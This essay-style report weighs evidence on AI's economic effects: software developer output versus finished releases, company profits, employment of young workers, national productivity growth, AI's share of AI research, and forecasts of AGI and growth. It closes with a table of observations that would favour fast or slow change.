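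Together the two companies had about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter, a pace of $108 billion a year, or less than 0.1 percent of world output. This figure leaves out other AI companies, and customers may gain much more than they pay, but some firms are paying for experiments they will abandon. OpenAI also lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue that quarter, by its own adjusted measure, so customers might have to pay more if investors stopped covering its losses.

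### From lines of code to finished software

Programmers took up AI early and keep detailed records of their work, so software is a good place to look for changes in output. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their completed pull requests within a year by using AI. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

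Some of that rise may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level had raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods put the average effect since adoption at only 14 and 18 percent, but these methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time. This effect grew from about 12 percent when a developer began using AI and kept increasing over the following months.

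At the company studied, AI helped much more in newer projects, where output rose by about 44 percent, than in projects created before 2022, where the rise was about 12 percent and could have been chance. Old code may delay the gains from AI as old factories delayed the gains from electricity. But the company doubled its output of pull requests in ten months, while factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors. The researchers regard the company as close to a best case, because it was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its developers' use of AI tools.

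The developers' extra output gave each reviewer about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent as the company turned to AI reviewers. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, which suggests that quality hadn't suddenly collapsed, but that measure could miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

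Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also measured the amount of finished software that developers released. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

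| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished versions | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. They also found that new apps had become more common in three of the four online software marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

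They attribute most of this shrinkage to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort needed at the next stage. At that elasticity, an unlimited amount of one task in the earlier example of two equally important tasks would raise output by only 26 percent.

Some of the shrinkage may come from how things were measured. AI can write long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines may not represent 17 times as much work. Apps could also improve without total use rising, because people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it can't distinguish poor new apps from ones people haven't found yet.

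In an earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of the functions (small units of code) that American programmers published in the language Python, but that this had increased the programmers' online code contributions by only 3.6 percent.

### Profits

In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on their earnings stayed at 37 percent.

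The benefits of AI could still be growing. Companies that had already gained from AI may be gaining more, which wouldn't show up in a count of companies that benefit. Competition can also pass the gains on to customers. If every law firm can draft a contract in half the time, clients will eventually expect to pay less, and the firms' profits may return to where they started.

In Yotzov's survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three. By contrast, 93 percent of the small-business owners who used AI in the Goldman Sachs survey said it had helped their business. But an owner can sincerely say this because AI writes her emails, even if her profits haven't changed.

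### Young workers

Firms that need fewer workers often start by hiring fewer people, since that is easier than laying anyone off. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that the small businesses surveyed were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. Any effect on jobs might therefore appear first among people starting their careers.

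Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have looked for this effect in payroll records. In their August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

Remote work could also explain the gap. Jobs that AI can help with mostly involve computers, so people can often do them from home. Beginners are harder to train remotely, and firms with many remote employees may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how often people do them at home. If the gap for young workers appears only in the remote jobs, AI is probably not the main cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring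 boom might also have contributed.

A study by Wu looked for an effect of AI on recent graduates and found none. This could be compatible with the Stanford result, because graduates who can't get a job exposed to AI may take a different kind of job. A young woman who wanted to be a programmer but became a sales manager would add to the gap in programming without adding to unemployment. She may still earn less or learn less than she would have as a programmer.

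The evidence that something has changed for young workers in these jobs seems fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused it is weaker. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 percent of owners who used AI said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, while 6 percent had cut jobs and 5 percent had added them.

### Economic growth

American output per hour of work grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, and by more than 2 percent in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI might explain some of the difference. A rough way to estimate its contribution is to multiply the share of working hours in which people use AI by how much more they get done in those hours.

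In August 2024, Americans used generative AI in between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of their working hours. If they got a third more done in those hours, AI would have raised total output per hour by 0.2 to 1.2 percent since ChatGPT's launch almost two years earlier, or 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year. AI might therefore have contributed anywhere from almost none to most of the faster growth. Its contribution has probably grown since then, because people use AI more and its tools are better.

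Productivity also varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as recessions and changes in which industries are growing. Building data centres adds to economic growth whether or not the AI they run proves useful. Anthropic alone has signed purchase and lease commitments worth about $895 billion, mostly for computing capacity. But if firms are spending time reorganising around AI, the J-curve would cause official figures to understate productivity.

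### AI research

AI companies report rapid changes in how they do AI research, and faster AI research could speed up everything else. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

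Both companies are measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Outsiders can check only what researchers publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code for AI research and found traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of the period it studied. The true share is probably higher, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. But contributors to public projects may have less access to AI than Anthropic's staff do.

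Having AI write most of the code doesn't make research several times faster, just as a 17-fold increase in lines of code didn't produce 17 times as many releases. So far, AI progress doesn't seem to be accelerating. Epoch AI's index of AI abilities has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, even as AI took over more of the programming.

This is some evidence against an explosion already under way, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years. AI's share of the research at Anthropic was tiny until early 2026, and new systems take months to design and train. Research may also be getting harder, in which case AI's help may have kept progress steady.

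### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. The table compares forecasts of AI's abilities with forecasts of its economic effects.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Three *AI 2027* authors, 2025 | Strong AGI, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AGI by a median date of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
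| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | People outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Productivity 1.4 percent higher after three years |
| Tyler Cowen, 2025 | Economic growth half a percentage point higher each year |
| Jones and Tonetti's slower path, 2026 | Growth of 2.5 percent a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti's faster path, 2026 | Growth above 6 percent a year by 2030 |

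The institute's panel used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the typical expert considered 80 percent likely. These experts therefore gave AGI about half that chance, roughly 40 percent, of arriving by 2050. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, whose median date was 2047.

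The executives' forecast amounts to just under half a percentage point of extra productivity a year, close to Cowen's guess for growth. But the executives were predicting AI's effect on existing firms, and they may not foresee it if new firms built around AI take their customers.

### Which observations would favour fast or slow change?

Both sides expect AI to gain users and revenue, so those gains would do little to settle the disagreement. The observations in the table would do more to settle it.

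| Where to look | Favours fast change | Favours slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Releases and use of new software catch up with coding | The gap persists even as AI tools improve |
| Competition | New firms built around AI quickly take customers from old ones | Old firms keep their customers and adopt AI gradually |
| Jobs | The gap spreads to experienced workers | The gap closes, or turns out to come from remote work |
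| Productivity | Industries that use AI most pull far ahead | Heavy and light users of AI grow at similar rates |
| AI research | AI systems improve faster as AI does more of the research | Progress stays steady even when AI does most of the research |

National productivity statistics could reveal very fast change within a year, but modest change could take many years to detect. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by about 1 percentage point from year to year. A jump from 2 to 6 percent would stand out in its first year. If AI added only half a point a year, as Cowen expects, economists would need about 16 years of data before the average increase was twice its standard error. Comparing industries or firms that use AI to different degrees could give an answer sooner.
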